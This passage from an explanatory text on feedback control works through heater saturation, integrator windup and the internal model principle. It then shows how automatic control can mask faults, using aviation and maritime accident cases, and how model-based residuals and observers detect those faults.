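So far the heater could always supply the heat the controller commanded. *Saturation* occurs when the command reaches its physical limit and can correct no further. The healthy heater must run at 100% to hold the room at 20 °C when it is −20 °C outdoors. If the outdoor temperature falls to −25 °C, the command stays at 100% and the room cools to 15 °C. Åström and Murray describe the loop as broken in this state, because the actuator stays at its limit whatever the measurement is. L is then zero and S is 1, so the room cools by a full degree for each further degree of cold outdoors.

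With integral action, the room stays at 20 °C until the outdoor temperature falls to −20 °C, where the heater saturates. Below that, the room abruptly starts to cool just as fast as an open-loop room would. If a fault removes a fifth of the heater's output, the heater saturates at −12 °C outdoors instead.

Integral action can also keep the room at the wrong temperature after the cold has passed. When it is −30 °C outdoors, the heater is saturated and the room is at 10 °C. A controller that adds 1 point per degree of error at each step then keeps raising its calculated command by 10 points a step. After ten steps the command may reach 200%, although the heater still receives 100%. When the outdoor temperature returns to 0 °C, the room heats to 40 °C, and the controller needs five steps to bring the command back down to 100%. Engineers call this *integrator windup*. They usually prevent it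 by feeding the actuator's actual output back to the controller, so that the calculated command stops near the limit.

Saturation can be disastrous for an unstable plant. An overheated room cools when the heater turns off, but an unstable aircraft moves further from its intended attitude if the controls cannot push back hard or soon enough. Stein concludes that feedback can stabilize such a plant only for limited disturbances and commands. In his simulations of the X-29, the aircraft followed small commands but went out of control after somewhat larger ones, because its control surfaces could not move fast enough. He suggests a similar cause for the 1989 crash of a Saab Gripen prototype. Media reports said that the control hardware had worked and blamed how the control program behaved when the surfaces reached their maximum speed. The official investigation had not finished when Stein gave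 the lecture on which his article is based.

### Perfect correction needs a model of the disturbance

Integral action removes the whole effect of a lasting 5 °C drop, but not of every disturbance. If the outdoor temperature keeps falling by 1 °C a step, the controller has to add 2.5 points a step to keep up. Because it adds 1 point a step for each degree of error, it keeps up only while the room is 2.5 °C too cold, and that error lasts as long as the fall does. If the outdoor temperature instead follows a regular daily cycle, swinging 5 °C either side of its average, and a step lasts an hour, the indoor temperature still swings about 2.9 °C either side of 20 °C.

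The *internal model principle* explains the difference. To cancel a disturbance completely, and keep doing so when the system's properties change slightly, a controller needs feedback from the controlled quantity and, inside the loop, a model of the process that generates the disturbance. Francis and Wonham proved this in *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators* (1975) and published a further account in *The internal model principle of control theory* (1976).

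Wonham (2018) points out in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* that an error-feedback controller receives no outside information to drive it when the error is zero. To keep the error at zero, the controller has to produce the right command by itself, so its internal behaviour has to match the disturbance's pattern. An integrator, the part of the controller that accumulates the error, holds its last value when the error is zero, which matches a disturbance that has shifted to a new constant value. A steadily falling temperature needs a second integrator, which holds a constant rate of change, and a daily cycle needs an internal oscillator with a 24-hour period.

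Without a suitable model, feedback can still reduce the error, but Wonham notes that making the error small then requires high loop gain, which delay and the waterbed effect limit. Feedforward can cancel the effect of the weather without such a model, but the internal model principle covers only cancellation that still works when the controller's parameters are slightly wrong.

The "model" here describes how a disturbance changes over time, not what causes it. An integrator matches any lasting shift, whether it comes from cold air, an open window or a burnt-out element. To correct a disturbance perfectly, designers therefore need to foresee how it will change over time, but they don't need to foresee its cause.

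### Does feedback handle the unexpected?

Åström and Murray count robustness to uncertainty among the main uses of feedback. When something changes the measured quantity, the controller detects the deviation and acts to reverse it, even if the designer did not anticipate the cause. A heating controller, for example, responds to a low temperature whether the cause is an open window or a weak heater.

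Feedback can correct a deviation only if it appears in the measurement. If a faulty gas boiler fills the room with carbon monoxide while the temperature stays at 20 °C, the thermostat does nothing.

The plant must also respond roughly as the designer expected, or feedback can cause or worsen a problem. Suppose a heat pump replaces the electric heater and its reversing valve sticks, so that it cools the room when it should heat it. As the room gets colder, the controller raises the command, which cools the room further, until the command saturates at 100%. An improvement can also cause trouble. If the owner insulates the room and halves its heat loss, each point of command adds 0.8 °C instead of 0.4 °C. The stepwise controller with 2.5 points per degree, which used to correct an error in one step, now swings between equal errors on either side of 20 °C.

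Even when feedback corrects an error, it gives little information about the cause. With integral action, the command settles at 62.5% when it is −5 °C outside. It settles at the same value at 0 °C if the heater has lost a fifth of its output or an open window has raised the heat loss by a quarter. The rise in the command shows that something has changed, but identifying it requires other evidence, such as the outdoor temperature.

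## What feedback hides: failing parts and false measurements

When integral action keeps a room at 20 °C despite a weakened heater, the occupant stays warm but doesn't feel the drop in temperature that would have revealed the fault. *Masking* occurs when feedback compensates for a fault and so hides its effect on the result. A faulty thermometer causes a different problem, because the controller holds the reading at 20 °C and the display looks normal even though the room is at the wrong temperature.

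### A heater that fails slowly

Suppose it is 0 °C outdoors and the heater has lost a fraction f of its output. Each 1% of command now adds 0.4 × (1 − f) degrees, so the command that holds the room at 20 °C is

u = 50 / (1 − f)

up to the limit of 100%. The table compares this with a fixed command of 50%.

| Output lost | Room with fixed command | Room with integral action | Command with integral action |
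|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 °C | 20 °C | 50% |
| 20% | 16 °C | 20 °C | 62.5% |
| 40% | 12 °C | 20 °C | 83.3% |
| 50% | 10 °C | 20 °C | 100% |
| 60% | 8 °C | 16 °C | 100% |

With a fixed command, the room cools as the heater fails, while the command stays the same. With integral action, the controller raises its command to compensate, so the only evidence of the fault is in the *control effort*, the size of that command. The temperature starts to fall only after the heater has lost half its output and has no margin left.

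Feedback also shortens the warning of a failure, which leaves less time to arrange a repair. Suppose a heater loses a tenth of its original output every month. With a fixed command, the room cools by 2 °C a month from the start. With integral action, it stays at 20 °C for five months and then cools by 4 °C a month. An occupant who notices a drop of 2 °C would notice after one month with the fixed command and after five and a half with integral action. By then the heater with integral action has lost 55% of its output and can't hold 20 °C on a freezing day at any setting. Its room is still never colder than the one with the fixed command, and after six months it is at 16 °C instead of 8 °C.

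Someone who watches the command could still misjudge how much time is left. The first month's loss raises the command by 5.6 percentage points. At that rate, the margin would last nine months. But the fifth month's loss raises the command by 16.7 points, and the heater saturates.

Weaker feedback hides less of a failure. After a 40% loss, the proportional controller with K = 22.5 lets the room cool to 18.75 °C, while a fixed command lets it cool to 12 °C. The temperature drop with the controller is about a sixth of the drop with the fixed command, but it still causes some discomfort and is still evidence of the failure.

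Cold weather also raises the command, so the command can help reveal a fault only alongside the outdoor temperature. Many fault detectors therefore compare commands and results with those predicted by a model of the healthy system.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, writing about industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), observes that sudden, complete breakdowns are relatively easy to identify, but that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by counteracting the changes it causes. The trend then becomes apparent only when it is beyond control. Her paper is an argument about design and does not measure how often this happens, but accident investigations have since documented cases.

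### An engine failure at 41,000 feet

On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 with 274 people on board was cruising about 300 nautical miles north-west of San Francisco when its outer right engine stopped responding to the throttle. The *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the next few minutes from the flight recorder.

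With less thrust on the right, the aircraft tended to turn and roll to the right. The autopilot countered by turning the control wheel to the left, which moves the ailerons and spoilers on the wings. It could not use the rudder, the surface on the tail that pilots use to correct uneven thrust. At about 10:12:42 the engine, which had been producing little thrust, flamed out.

| Time | Control wheel, turned left | Bank of the aircraft |
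|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° | about 2° left |
| 10:13:05 | about 20° | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9°, the autopilot's limit | about 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | about 22.9° | level |
| 10:14:33 | 22° | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | 20° | 64° right |

In the first 73 seconds, the wheel's deflection more than tripled, while the bank changed by about one degree. In the next 67 seconds, the wheel hardly moved, and the aircraft rolled from about 3° left to 64° right. In the same way, the temperature of the room with the failing heater stays steady while the command rises, then falls once the command reaches its limit.

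The captain then disconnected the autopilot. The aircraft rolled over and fell to about 9,500 feet before he regained control. Two people were seriously injured, and the forces of the dive tore off parts of the tail.

The cognitive scientist Donald Norman used this accident as an example of automation that gives its operators too little information. *The "Problem" of Automation* (Norman, 1989) describes the crew as unaware of the developing problem, which is only partly right. According to the NTSB, the captain knew about the engine throughout, because the flight engineer had told him. He did not know how much of the autopilot's available correction the failure had already used up. By 10:14:00, the heading had changed by only about 4°. Apart from the falling airspeed, the only sign in the cockpit that control was getting worse was the growing deflection of the wheel, which he did not regularly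 check and was not holding.

The loss of airspeed was visible because the automation could not correct it. The three working engines were already near their cruising limit, so the aircraft slowed from 251 knots to 221. The captain concentrated on this real danger while the autopilot was still hiding the tendency to roll.

Masking explains only part of the accident. From 10:13:58 the aircraft banked right, and for 52 seconds the attitude indicator, next to the airspeed indicator, showed the bank increasing. The captain did not notice until he disconnected the autopilot. The NTSB concluded that the autopilot had "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control, but named the captain's preoccupation with the malfunction and his failure to monitor the instruments as the probable cause. It listed over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. The same engine had lost thrust on two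 earlier flights that month, and those crews had restarted it at a lower altitude and continued to their destinations.

### Ice on the wings

In the China Airlines case, a part of the aircraft failed, but Comair flight 3272, a twin-engine turboprop, crashed near Detroit on 9 January 1997 after a change in how the aircraft flew. According to the NTSB's *Comair Findings*, a thin, rough layer of ice probably built up on the wings as it descended from 7,000 to 4,000 feet. The pilots may not have been able to see the ice.

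Ice reduces a wing's lift and can affect one wing more than the other. During the approach the autopilot flew a series of descents, turns and speed changes, and the NTSB found that the pilots might therefore not have noticed the aircraft's performance gradually worsening. In the final left turn, the ice tended to roll the aircraft further left, and holding the intended bank required increasing force on the wheel towards the right. The NTSB thought pilots flying by hand would probably have felt this force and responded, for example by increasing speed.

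The autopilot disconnected during this turn, at 4,000 feet, after the aircraft had already exceeded the largest bank that the autopilot was allowed to command. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Thin, Rough Ice Accumulation Causes Twin-turboprop Aircraft Upset* (1999) recounts that the aircraft rolled until it was nearly upside down and fell to the ground, killing all 29 people on board. The NTSB found that a warning when the aircraft first exceeded the autopilot's bank limit might have enabled the pilots to avoid the upset.

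The autopilot appeared to be working normally, and it disconnected as its designers intended. The target it was given was also a problem, because the pilots had accepted an assigned speed of 150 knots with the flaps retracted, which the NTSB considered potentially unsafe in icing conditions. An autopilot can follow such an instruction perfectly while the aircraft has too little margin above its stalling speed. The stall warning did not help enough either, because its designers had not allowed for ice, which makes a wing stall at a higher speed.

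The evidence for masking is weaker here than in the China Airlines case, because the findings about what the pilots would have felt are judgements about a hypothetical flight. The NTSB mainly blamed the US Federal Aviation Administration for inadequate icing standards, for failing to ensure that airlines adopted an approved de-icing procedure and for not requiring adequate minimum speeds in ice. But it also concluded that pilots need to disconnect the autopilot in icing conditions to sense the effects of the ice.

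### A fuel leak and a turned wheel

A crew can also discover a masked fault in time. Norman quotes a report that an airline captain submitted to a confidential NASA safety programme in 1987. Shortly after the aircraft levelled off at 35,000 feet, the second officer noticed that the level in fuel tank 3 was falling, although all three engines were drawing from tank 2.

The captain sent the second officer to the cabin to look at the wing. While he was gone, the captain noticed that the control wheel was turned to the right and told the first officer to disconnect the autopilot. The aircraft began to roll, which confirmed that one side was heavier. The second officer came back and reported fuel streaming from the wing. By then the two sides were about 2,000 pounds out of balance.

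Two pieces of evidence remained visible despite the autopilot's correction. The wheel showed the control effort, but neither pilot noticed it until the fuel gauge prompted them to look. The gauge was more useful because neither the autopilot nor anything else was compensating for the falling fuel level, which would have hidden it.

Norman later took part in an informal replay of the incident in a flight simulator. The second officer again missed the position of the wheel, even though he had read the report on the incident. Norman judged that the wheel's position was not a very noticeable clue. One replay is weak evidence, but it suggests that displaying the control effort is of little use if the display is easy to overlook.

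Disconnecting the autopilot was a good test because it stopped the correction and let the fault's effect appear. The occupant of the heated room could do the same by fixing the command at 50% when it is 0 °C outdoors. The room would then cool by 20 × f degrees, which measures how much of the fault's effect the controller had been correcting.

The test becomes more dangerous as the fault grows. After a 50% loss, fixing the command at 50% cools the room to 10 °C, which is unpleasant but harmless for an evening. With a large enough fault, an aircraft may be impossible to recover. The crew with the fuel leak disconnected the autopilot while it could still correct further, and they were ready for the aircraft to roll. The China Airlines captain disconnected the autopilot more than a minute after it had reached its limit, and the Comair pilots had no warning that theirs was about to disconnect.

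### A thermometer that reads too high

In all these cases the autopilot's measurements were good enough to counter the fault for a time. If the heater works properly but the thermometer reads 3 °C too high, a controller with integral action lowers the command until the reading is 20 °C, which leaves the true temperature at 17 °C. At 0 °C outdoors, the command falls from 50% to 42.5%. The occupant is cold, but the display shows the requested temperature.

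With a fixed command of 50%, the room would have stayed at 20 °C. The thermometer would have shown 23 °C without affecting the heater. With feedback, a measurement error causes an error in the result because the controller acts on the measurement.

Proportional control passes on most of the error too. Let b be the amount by which the thermometer reads high, and L the loop gain. The controller responds to the false part of the reading as it would to real warmth, so the room's deviation x from 20 °C satisfies

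x = −L × (x + b)

which gives

x = −b × L / (1 + L)

With L = 9, a bias of 3 °C makes the room 2.7 °C too cold. The same loop leaves 1/(1 + L), or a tenth, of a disturbance's effect. The two fractions always add up to one:

1 / (1 + L) + L / (1 + L) = 1

A controller that removes 90% of the effect of a lasting change in the weather therefore passes on 90% of a lasting error in its thermometer. Raising the gain increases both percentages by the same amount. The designer can use different gains at different frequencies, for example to correct slow changes in the weather while ignoring rapid fluctuations in the reading. But this does not help with a constant bias in the thermometer, because the controller cannot distinguish it from a lasting change in temperature.

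The command gives only a weak clue to the bias, because a healthy system also needs a command of 42.5% when it is 3 °C outdoors. The direction of the change can also mislead, since a weak heater makes the command rise, which suggests strain, but this thermometer makes it fall, as if the heating had less work to do.

The effect of a stuck thermometer depends on the value at which it sticks. If the setpoint is 20 °C and the thermometer sticks at 19 °C, integral action keeps raising the command until the heater saturates, and the room heats to 40 °C. If it sticks at 21 °C, the heater switches off and the room falls to 0 °C. The occupant will soon notice either failure. If it sticks at exactly 20 °C, the error is zero and the command stays where it was. The system is now open-loop, so the room remains comfortable only until the weather changes, while the display continues to show 20 °C.

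### Minus eight feet

A false measurement and masking can occur together, as they did on Turkish Airlines flight 1951. On 25 February 2009, this Boeing 737 was approaching Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. It had two radio altimeters, which measure height by bouncing radio waves off the ground. At nearly 2,000 feet, the left one read −8 feet.

The autothrottle, which controls engine power, took its height readings from the left altimeter. It reduced the engines to idle, as it normally does just before touchdown. The autopilot used the right altimeter, which was working, and kept following the approach path. As the aircraft slowed and its wings produced less lift, the autopilot raised the nose to stay on that path.

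The autopilot thereby hid one effect of the autothrottle's error, so a pilot checking only the approach path would have seen nothing wrong. The speed and the raised nose, however, showed that the aircraft was losing energy. A stall warning came at about 460 feet. The crew did not recover in time, and the aircraft crashed in a field short of the runway, killing nine people.

The two altimeters differed by nearly 2,000 feet, so comparing them would have detected the fault, but the autothrottle did not compare them. It would have switched to the right-hand altimeter only if the left one's signal had been marked as invalid, and the reading of −8 feet was not.

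### Seventeen miles off course

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, at about 22:25 on 10 June 1995, with 1,509 people on board. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) found that the ship was about 17 nautical miles west of its intended track.

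The ship had left Bermuda for Boston at about noon the day before. Its autopilot compared the position from a GPS receiver with the planned track and steered to correct any difference, including drift from wind and current. About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the receiver's antenna came loose, and the receiver switched to dead reckoning.

The dead-reckoned position did not account for the wind and sea, which were pushing the ship to the west-south-west. The autopilot kept the estimated position on the planned track while the ship moved steadily away from it. The ship drifted seventeen miles in about 33 and a half hours, an average of half a knot. The crew's displays showed the ship within 200 metres of its track less than two hours before it grounded.

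The receiver did signal the fault. It was designed to chirp for one second when it lost the satellites, and its small screen then displayed "DR" for dead reckoning and "SOL" to show that it had no valid satellite position. It also marked its output data as invalid, but the autopilot's program did not check for that mark, and nobody had connected an external alarm to the receiver. The officers read the coordinates off the same screen every hour and did not notice the letters beside them.

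Their hourly checks could not reveal the error, because the positions they plotted on the chart came from the GPS receiver. When the captain compared the chart and the radar map with the planned track, all three agreed, but the radar map used the same GPS position as the chart.

The ship also had Loran-C, a radio navigation system that calculated its position from land-based transmitters, independently of the GPS. Loran-C was working throughout, and after the grounding it showed the ship's correct position, while the GPS position was at least 15 miles off. The officers regarded Loran-C as a backup for the GPS, so they had little reason to consult it while the GPS seemed to be working. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two positions at 17:00 and 18:00 that day and found them about a mile apart. This is hard to reconcile with the drift, which at half a knot would already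 have reached about 14 miles.

The officers also had evidence from outside the navigation system, but they interpreted it in light of the GPS position or did not act on it. At about 18:45 the chief officer saw a radar echo where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. He assumed it was that buoy, although he could not see the buoy itself in the sun's glare. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the captain that he had, because the GPS showed the ship on track. Lookouts reported red lights, probably from radio towers on Nantucket, which ships in the traffic lanes normally cannot see. Later they reported blue and white water ahead.

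A depth alarm could have warned the crew perhaps 40 minutes before the grounding, but it was set to 0 metres, the setting for port, instead of the usual 3 metres. Depth was a particularly good check because the autopilot did not control it and measuring it did not require the GPS. The depth reading served the same purpose as the fuel gauge on the leaking airliner.

### Comparing several thermometers

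A second thermometer on the same wall lets the controller detect a false reading. Suppose one thermometer reads 3 °C high, the other is correct, and the controller uses their average. With integral action, the average settles at 20 °C, so the room settles at 18.5 °C and the thermometers read 21.5 °C and 18.5 °C. The error in the room has halved, and the 3 °C difference between the readings is visible.

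This difference is a clearer sign of a fault than either reading alone. If the sun comes out or someone opens a door, both thermometers change by about the same amount, and the difference stays at 3 °C. The comparison also requires no knowledge of the heater, the room or the weather, but it does not show which thermometer is faulty.

With three thermometers, the controller can use the middle reading, as in the three-channel systems Stengel describes. If one reads 3 °C high, the middle reading is still correct and the room stays at 20 °C. Averaging all three would leave the room at 19 °C. Selecting the middle reading, or *voting*, removes the effect of a single bad sensor, however large its error.

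Voting can also mask a fault. The room stays at 20 °C after the first thermometer fails, so the occupant may not know that the system has lost its protection. If a second thermometer also starts to read 3 °C high, the controller accepts the false reading and rejects the only correct thermometer, and the room falls to 17 °C. Voting systems therefore need an alarm that reports any disagreement, even when the vote has corrected for it.

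The benefit of voting depends on the sensors failing independently. Suppose each thermometer has a 1% chance of failing during a winter. In the worst case, where any two failed thermometers err in the same direction, the vote goes wrong if at least two of the three fail. With p for the chance that one fails, the probability is

3p² − 2p³ ≈ 0.03%

or about one winter in 3,400, compared with one in 100 for a single thermometer.

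Now suppose that a tenth of each thermometer's failures come from a cause that affects all three at once, such as a shared power supply or a calibration mistake. Reliability engineers call this a *common-cause failure*. The shared cause alone has a 0.1% chance of spoiling the vote. Adding the remaining independent failures brings the total to about 0.12%, or one winter in 800. A fourth and fifth thermometer of the same kind would not bring the total below 0.1%, because the shared cause would affect them too.

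A shared location has the same effect. In Pearson's example of the thermostat on the wall behind the ovens, two more thermometers on that wall would have given the same warm reading, and all three would have been accurate for that spot. A thermometer in the cold study would have shown a lower temperature. Voting could have made things worse, since the controller would have ignored the study's reading, the only one that mattered to the person there.

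A useful comparison therefore needs sensors that are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason. On the *Royal Majesty*, GPS and Loran-C used different transmitters and separate receivers, and a depth sounder does not use radio navigation. Very different sensors are harder to compare, though. Near Bermuda, the ship's navigator expected GPS and Loran-C to differ by half a mile to a mile even when both worked, so a check there would have had to allow for that difference. A depth reading can rule out many positions but can't establish exactly where a ship is.

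People can also wrongly suspect a common-cause failure. During the China Airlines dive, the captain saw his attitude indicator show an extreme bank and checked the first officer's indicator and the standby. All three agreed and were almost certainly right, but the pilots thought the instruments had failed. The NTSB concluded that the crew had become disoriented and could not believe what they saw. Agreement between sensors is strong evidence only if a shared failure is less likely than the event they indicate, and a 747 on its side must have seemed very unlikely to the pilots.

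### Which evidence remains

A faulty heater and a leaky room can produce the same temperature and the same command, but the two faults can be distinguished with an electricity meter. A room whose heat loss has risen by a quarter needs 1,250 watts instead of 1,000. A heater that has lost a fifth of its output still supplies 1,000 watts, and if its burnt-out parts draw no current, it uses no more electricity than before.

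A biased thermometer and a wrong set point are also easy to confuse. If someone sets the controller to 17 °C by mistake, the room is at 17 °C and the command is 42.5%, just as when the set point is 20 °C and the thermometer reads 3 °C high. Only the reading differs. With the wrong set point, the thermometer correctly shows 17 °C, and anyone who knows what the temperature should be can see the mistake. The biased thermometer shows 20 °C, so finding the error takes a second thermometer or a person who feels cold.

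The table shows all four problems at an outdoor temperature of 0 °C. The open-loop system has a fixed command, and the closed-loop system uses integral action. For the open-loop system, a wrong set point means that someone chose the command that suits 17 °C.

| Problem | Open loop: result | Open loop: command | Closed loop: result | Closed loop: command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actuator fault: heater loses 20% of its output | Room falls to 16 °C, and the thermometer shows it | Stays at 50%; no sign of the fault | Room stays at 20 °C; no sign of the fault until the heater saturates | Rises to 62.5%, as it would in colder weather |
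| Plant change: heat loss rises by a quarter | Room falls to 16 °C, and the thermometer shows it | Stays at 50%; no sign of the change | Room stays at 20 °C; no sign of the change until the heater saturates | Rises to 62.5%, the same as for the weak heater |
| Sensor bias: thermometer reads 3 °C high | Room stays at 20 °C, but the thermometer shows 23 °C | Stays at 50%, which is correct | Room falls to 17 °C, but the thermometer shows 20 °C | Falls to 42.5%, as it would in milder weather |
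| Wrong set point: 17 °C instead of 20 °C | Room is at 17 °C, and the thermometer shows it | 42.5%, as chosen | Room is at 17 °C, and the thermometer shows it | 42.5%, which is correct for the wrong target |

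## Detecting faults by comparing a system with its model

When feedback masks a weak heater, a monitor that receives the command can still calculate the temperature a healthy heater would produce and compare it with the measurement. The *residual* is the measured value minus the value that a model of the healthy system predicts. At 0 °C outdoors the model of the room predicts 0.4 × u, so the residual is

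r = T − 0.4 × u

In a healthy room that has settled, r is zero at every command. A monitor can also learn normal behavior from recorded data, but a formula makes it easier to see why the method works and where it fails.

### The same residual with and without feedback

Suppose an air conditioner in the room gets stuck on and removes 200 watts of heat. At a heat loss of 50 watts per degree, the room settles 4 °C below the temperature the command should produce.

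| Control | Measured temperature | Command | Predicted temperature | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed command | 16 °C | 50% | 20 °C | −4 °C |
| Proportional, K = 22.5 | 19.6 °C | 59% | 23.6 °C | −4 °C |
| Integral action | 20 °C | 60% | 24 °C | −4 °C |

Feedback moves the fault's effect from the temperature to the command, but the residual uses both. If a fault lowers the temperature by a °C, then T = 0.4 × u − a and r = −a, whatever rule the controller uses to choose u. A thermometer that reads 3 °C high gives a residual of +3 °C with either a fixed command or integral action.

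Classens, Ickenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Fault Detection for Closed-Loop Linear Uncertain Systems*, give the general result for linear systems. When the model is exact, the residual has the same form in open and closed loop:

r = F × (G_d × d + G_f × f)

Here d is the disturbance, f is the fault, G_d and G_f describe how each affects the measurement, and F is a filter that the designer chooses. Neither the set point nor the controller appears in the formula.

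Masking therefore hides a fault from someone who watches only the result, but not necessarily from a monitor that also receives the command. Stoustrup and Niemann (2010) likewise note in *Active Fault Diagnosis by Controller Modification* that detection works in closed loop "provided that the control signal is known".

The result applies to faults that add a fixed amount to the measurement. A weak heater instead reduces the effect of each point of command, so its residual is −0.4 × f × u, where f is now the fraction of output lost. Feedback raises u, which makes this residual larger in magnitude. After a 20% loss, the residual is −4 °C with a fixed command and −5 °C with integral action. After a 40% loss, it is −8 °C with a fixed command and −13.3 °C with integral action.

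### Observers

The formula for r assumes that the temperature has settled. Suppose the room's temperature moves halfway to its final value each hour, and the command to a working heater rises from 50% to 60%. The room is still at 20 °C at that moment, so the residual jumps to −4 °C, the same value as for the jammed air conditioner. An hour later the residual is still −2 °C.

Engineers avoid such false alarms with an *observer*, which in control engineering is a calculation, not a person. It runs a model of the plant alongside the real one, with the same commands, and keeps correcting the model towards the measurements. If T̂ is the estimated temperature, the hourly calculation for the room is

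T̂(next) = T̂ + 0.5 × (0.4 × u − T̂) + c × (T − T̂)

The middle term moves the estimate halfway to the temperature that the command should produce. The last term moves it towards the thermometer reading, and c sets the strength of this correction. The residual is T − T̂. When the air conditioner jams, subtracting the observer's equation from the room's gives

r(next) = (0.5 − c) × r − 2

The room and the model both receive the command, so it cancels out of the residual. The residual is therefore the same in open and closed loop at every hour, even while the temperature is still changing.

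With c = 0, the residual goes from 0 to −2, −3 and −3.5 °C and approaches −4 °C. With c = 0.5, it goes to −2 °C and stays there. The stronger correction removes an error in the starting estimate within an hour, while the model alone would only halve it, but it also halves the residual that the fault eventually produces.

Many controllers already contain an observer to estimate quantities that no sensor measures. Stoustrup, Grimble and Niemann (1997) point out in *Design of Integrated Systems for the Control and Detection of Actuator/Sensor Faults* that one observer can serve both the controller and the fault detector. This saves computation, but an error in the shared program could disrupt both the control and the fault detection.

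A nonzero residual is enough to detect a fault, but choosing a response may also require knowing the fault's size. In *Design of Linear Residual Generators for Combined Fault Detection and Estimation*, Venkateswaran and Kravaris (2025) design observers for nonlinear processes that estimate this size without being affected by disturbances. They show that estimation requires stricter conditions than detection alone, and that the designer must know in advance how the fault develops, for example as a sudden step or a steady drift. They illustrate the method with a simulated chemical reactor with possible faults in its cooling system and its analytical sensor. In the heated room, a residual of −5 °C under integral action indicates a 20% loss of output only if the heater is already known to be the faulty part.

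### Errors in the model

Suppose each point of command really adds 0.38 °C in the healthy room, while the monitor's model still uses 0.4 °C. The residual is then −0.02 × u instead of zero. With a fixed command of 50%, it is −1 °C. With integral action, it is −1.05 °C at a set point of 20 °C and −1.26 °C at 24 °C. The residual now depends on the set point and the controller, as the equations of Classens and colleagues predict for any model error.

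This 5% error produces the same residual as a heater that has lost 5% of its output. Measuring the room's response while the heater is known to be working properly would remove the error, but only if the response stays the same afterwards. If wind changes the room's heat loss by 5% from day to day, the monitor cannot reliably detect a heater fault of that size.

Designers can choose the filter F to allow for such errors. Classens and colleagues simulated two masses joined by springs and dampers, in which one spring and one damper could each differ from the model by up to 5%. They added a disturbance of amplitude 0.25 to one position measurement and later a fault of amplitude 0.2 to both measurements. In 50 versions of the system, the residuals stayed below the alarm threshold without the fault and exceeded it with the fault, even though the fault was smaller than the disturbance. They drew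 the threshold for illustration, knowing which signals they had added, so the simulation does not measure how often the method would fail on a real machine.

Model error also affects whether engineers should design the controller and the detector separately. Stoustrup and colleagues show that with a good model, engineers can optimize the two separately without losing performance, because the controller does not affect the residual. If the detector has to tolerate a poor model, the best design of each depends on the other, and separate design gives a worse result.

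### A weak heater or a colder day

Even with an exact model, the residual may not reveal the cause. Under integral action, a heater that has lost 20% of its output when it is 0 °C outdoors and a healthy heater when it is −5 °C outdoors both receive a 62.5% command, so they give the same residual, −5 °C.

Suppose the outdoor temperature varies by up to 5 °C either side of 0 °C and the monitor does not measure it. To exclude false alarms, the designer has to set the alarm for residuals below −5 °C. With outdoor temperature T_out and a fraction f of output lost, the residual is

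r = 20 − (20 − T_out) / (1 − f)

On an average day, the residual falls below the alarm threshold of −5 °C only when the heater has lost more than 20% of its output. On a day 5 °C warmer, the mild weather cancels part of the fault's effect, so the loss must exceed 40% to set off the alarm. On the coldest day, the weather alone brings the residual to the threshold, so any loss sets off the alarm.

An outdoor thermometer lets the monitor subtract the weather:

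r = T − T_out − 0.4 × u

If that thermometer is accurate to within 1 °C, the threshold can move to −1 °C. The table gives the loss of output above which the alarm sounds when the room's controller uses integral action. The second row is for a day at 0 °C.

| Monitor | Weather or reading error adds to the fault's effect | No weather change or reading error | Weather or reading error cancels part of the effect |
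|---|---|---|---|
| No outdoor thermometer, weather within 5 °C | Any loss | 20% | 40% |
| Outdoor thermometer accurate to 1 °C | Any loss | About 5% | About 9% |

The last column gives the loss above which detection is certain. Rank and Niemann (1998) derive a general condition for certain detection in *Norm based Threshold Selection for Fault Detectors*. A detector gives no false alarms if its threshold is at least as large as the disturbances' greatest possible effect on the residual. A fault must then change the residual by more than twice that effect to be sure of detection, because a disturbance may act in the opposite direction. On the warm day, a 40% loss changes the room's residual by 10 °C, which is twice the weather's maximum effect of 5 °C.

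A smaller fault may still set off the alarm if the disturbance moves the residual in the same direction as the fault. The guarantee is therefore conservative, and a designer who can accept some false alarms may prefer a lower threshold. Rank and Niemann also warn against judging a detector only by how well it suppresses disturbances. For example, halving the residual halves the effect of the weather, but it also halves the effect of the fault, so the smallest detectable loss stays the same.

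### How many measurements a detector needs

The outdoor thermometer helps because it responds to the weather but not to the heater. According to Gustafsson's *Statistical Signal Processing Approaches to Fault Detection*, designers can always construct a residual unaffected by disturbances in a linear system if there are more measurements than disturbances and the monitor uses a long enough series of readings. The room has one unknown disturbance, the weather, so it takes two thermometers to guarantee such a residual.

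A residual that ignores the disturbances may ignore the fault as well. Varga (2018), in *Fault Detection and Isolation Tools (FDITOOLS) User's Guide*, gives the test for whether this can be avoided. A fault is *detectable* if a designer can build a filter whose residual responds to it whatever the commands and disturbances are. The condition is

rank [G_d G_f] > rank G_d

The *rank* is the number of independent patterns in the measurements. Without an outdoor thermometer, the weather and the heater both shift the same single reading, so there is only one pattern and the rank on each side is 1. With an outdoor thermometer, a warmer day raises both readings, which gives the pattern (1, 1). The jammed air conditioner or weak heater changes only the indoor reading, which gives the pattern (1, 0). The left-hand rank is now 2, so the fault is detectable.

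The room without an outdoor thermometer fails this test because the test allows disturbances of any size. If the weather stays within 5 °C of its average, however, a loss above 40% is certain to show.

Identifying the faulty part requires more evidence than detecting that a fault exists. Varga describes a set of residuals that respond to different faults, so that each fault has a *signature*, the pattern of residuals it changes. An electricity meter can provide a second residual for the room, which is the measured power minus 20 watts for each point of command. The table assumes integral action, 0 °C outdoors and burnt-out elements that draw no current.

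| Fault or change | Temperature residual | Power residual |
|---|---|---|
| Heater loses 20% of its output | −5 °C | −250 W |
| Heat loss rises by a quarter | −5 °C | 0 |
| Thermometer reads 3 °C high | +3 °C | 0 |
| Thermometer reads 5 °C low | −5 °C | 0 |

Only the weak heater changes the power residual. The meter cannot distinguish increased heat loss from a thermometer that reads too low, because both make the controller supply 1,250 watts while the display shows 20 °C. To tell them apart, the monitor needs another indoor thermometer.

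### Small faults and slow drift

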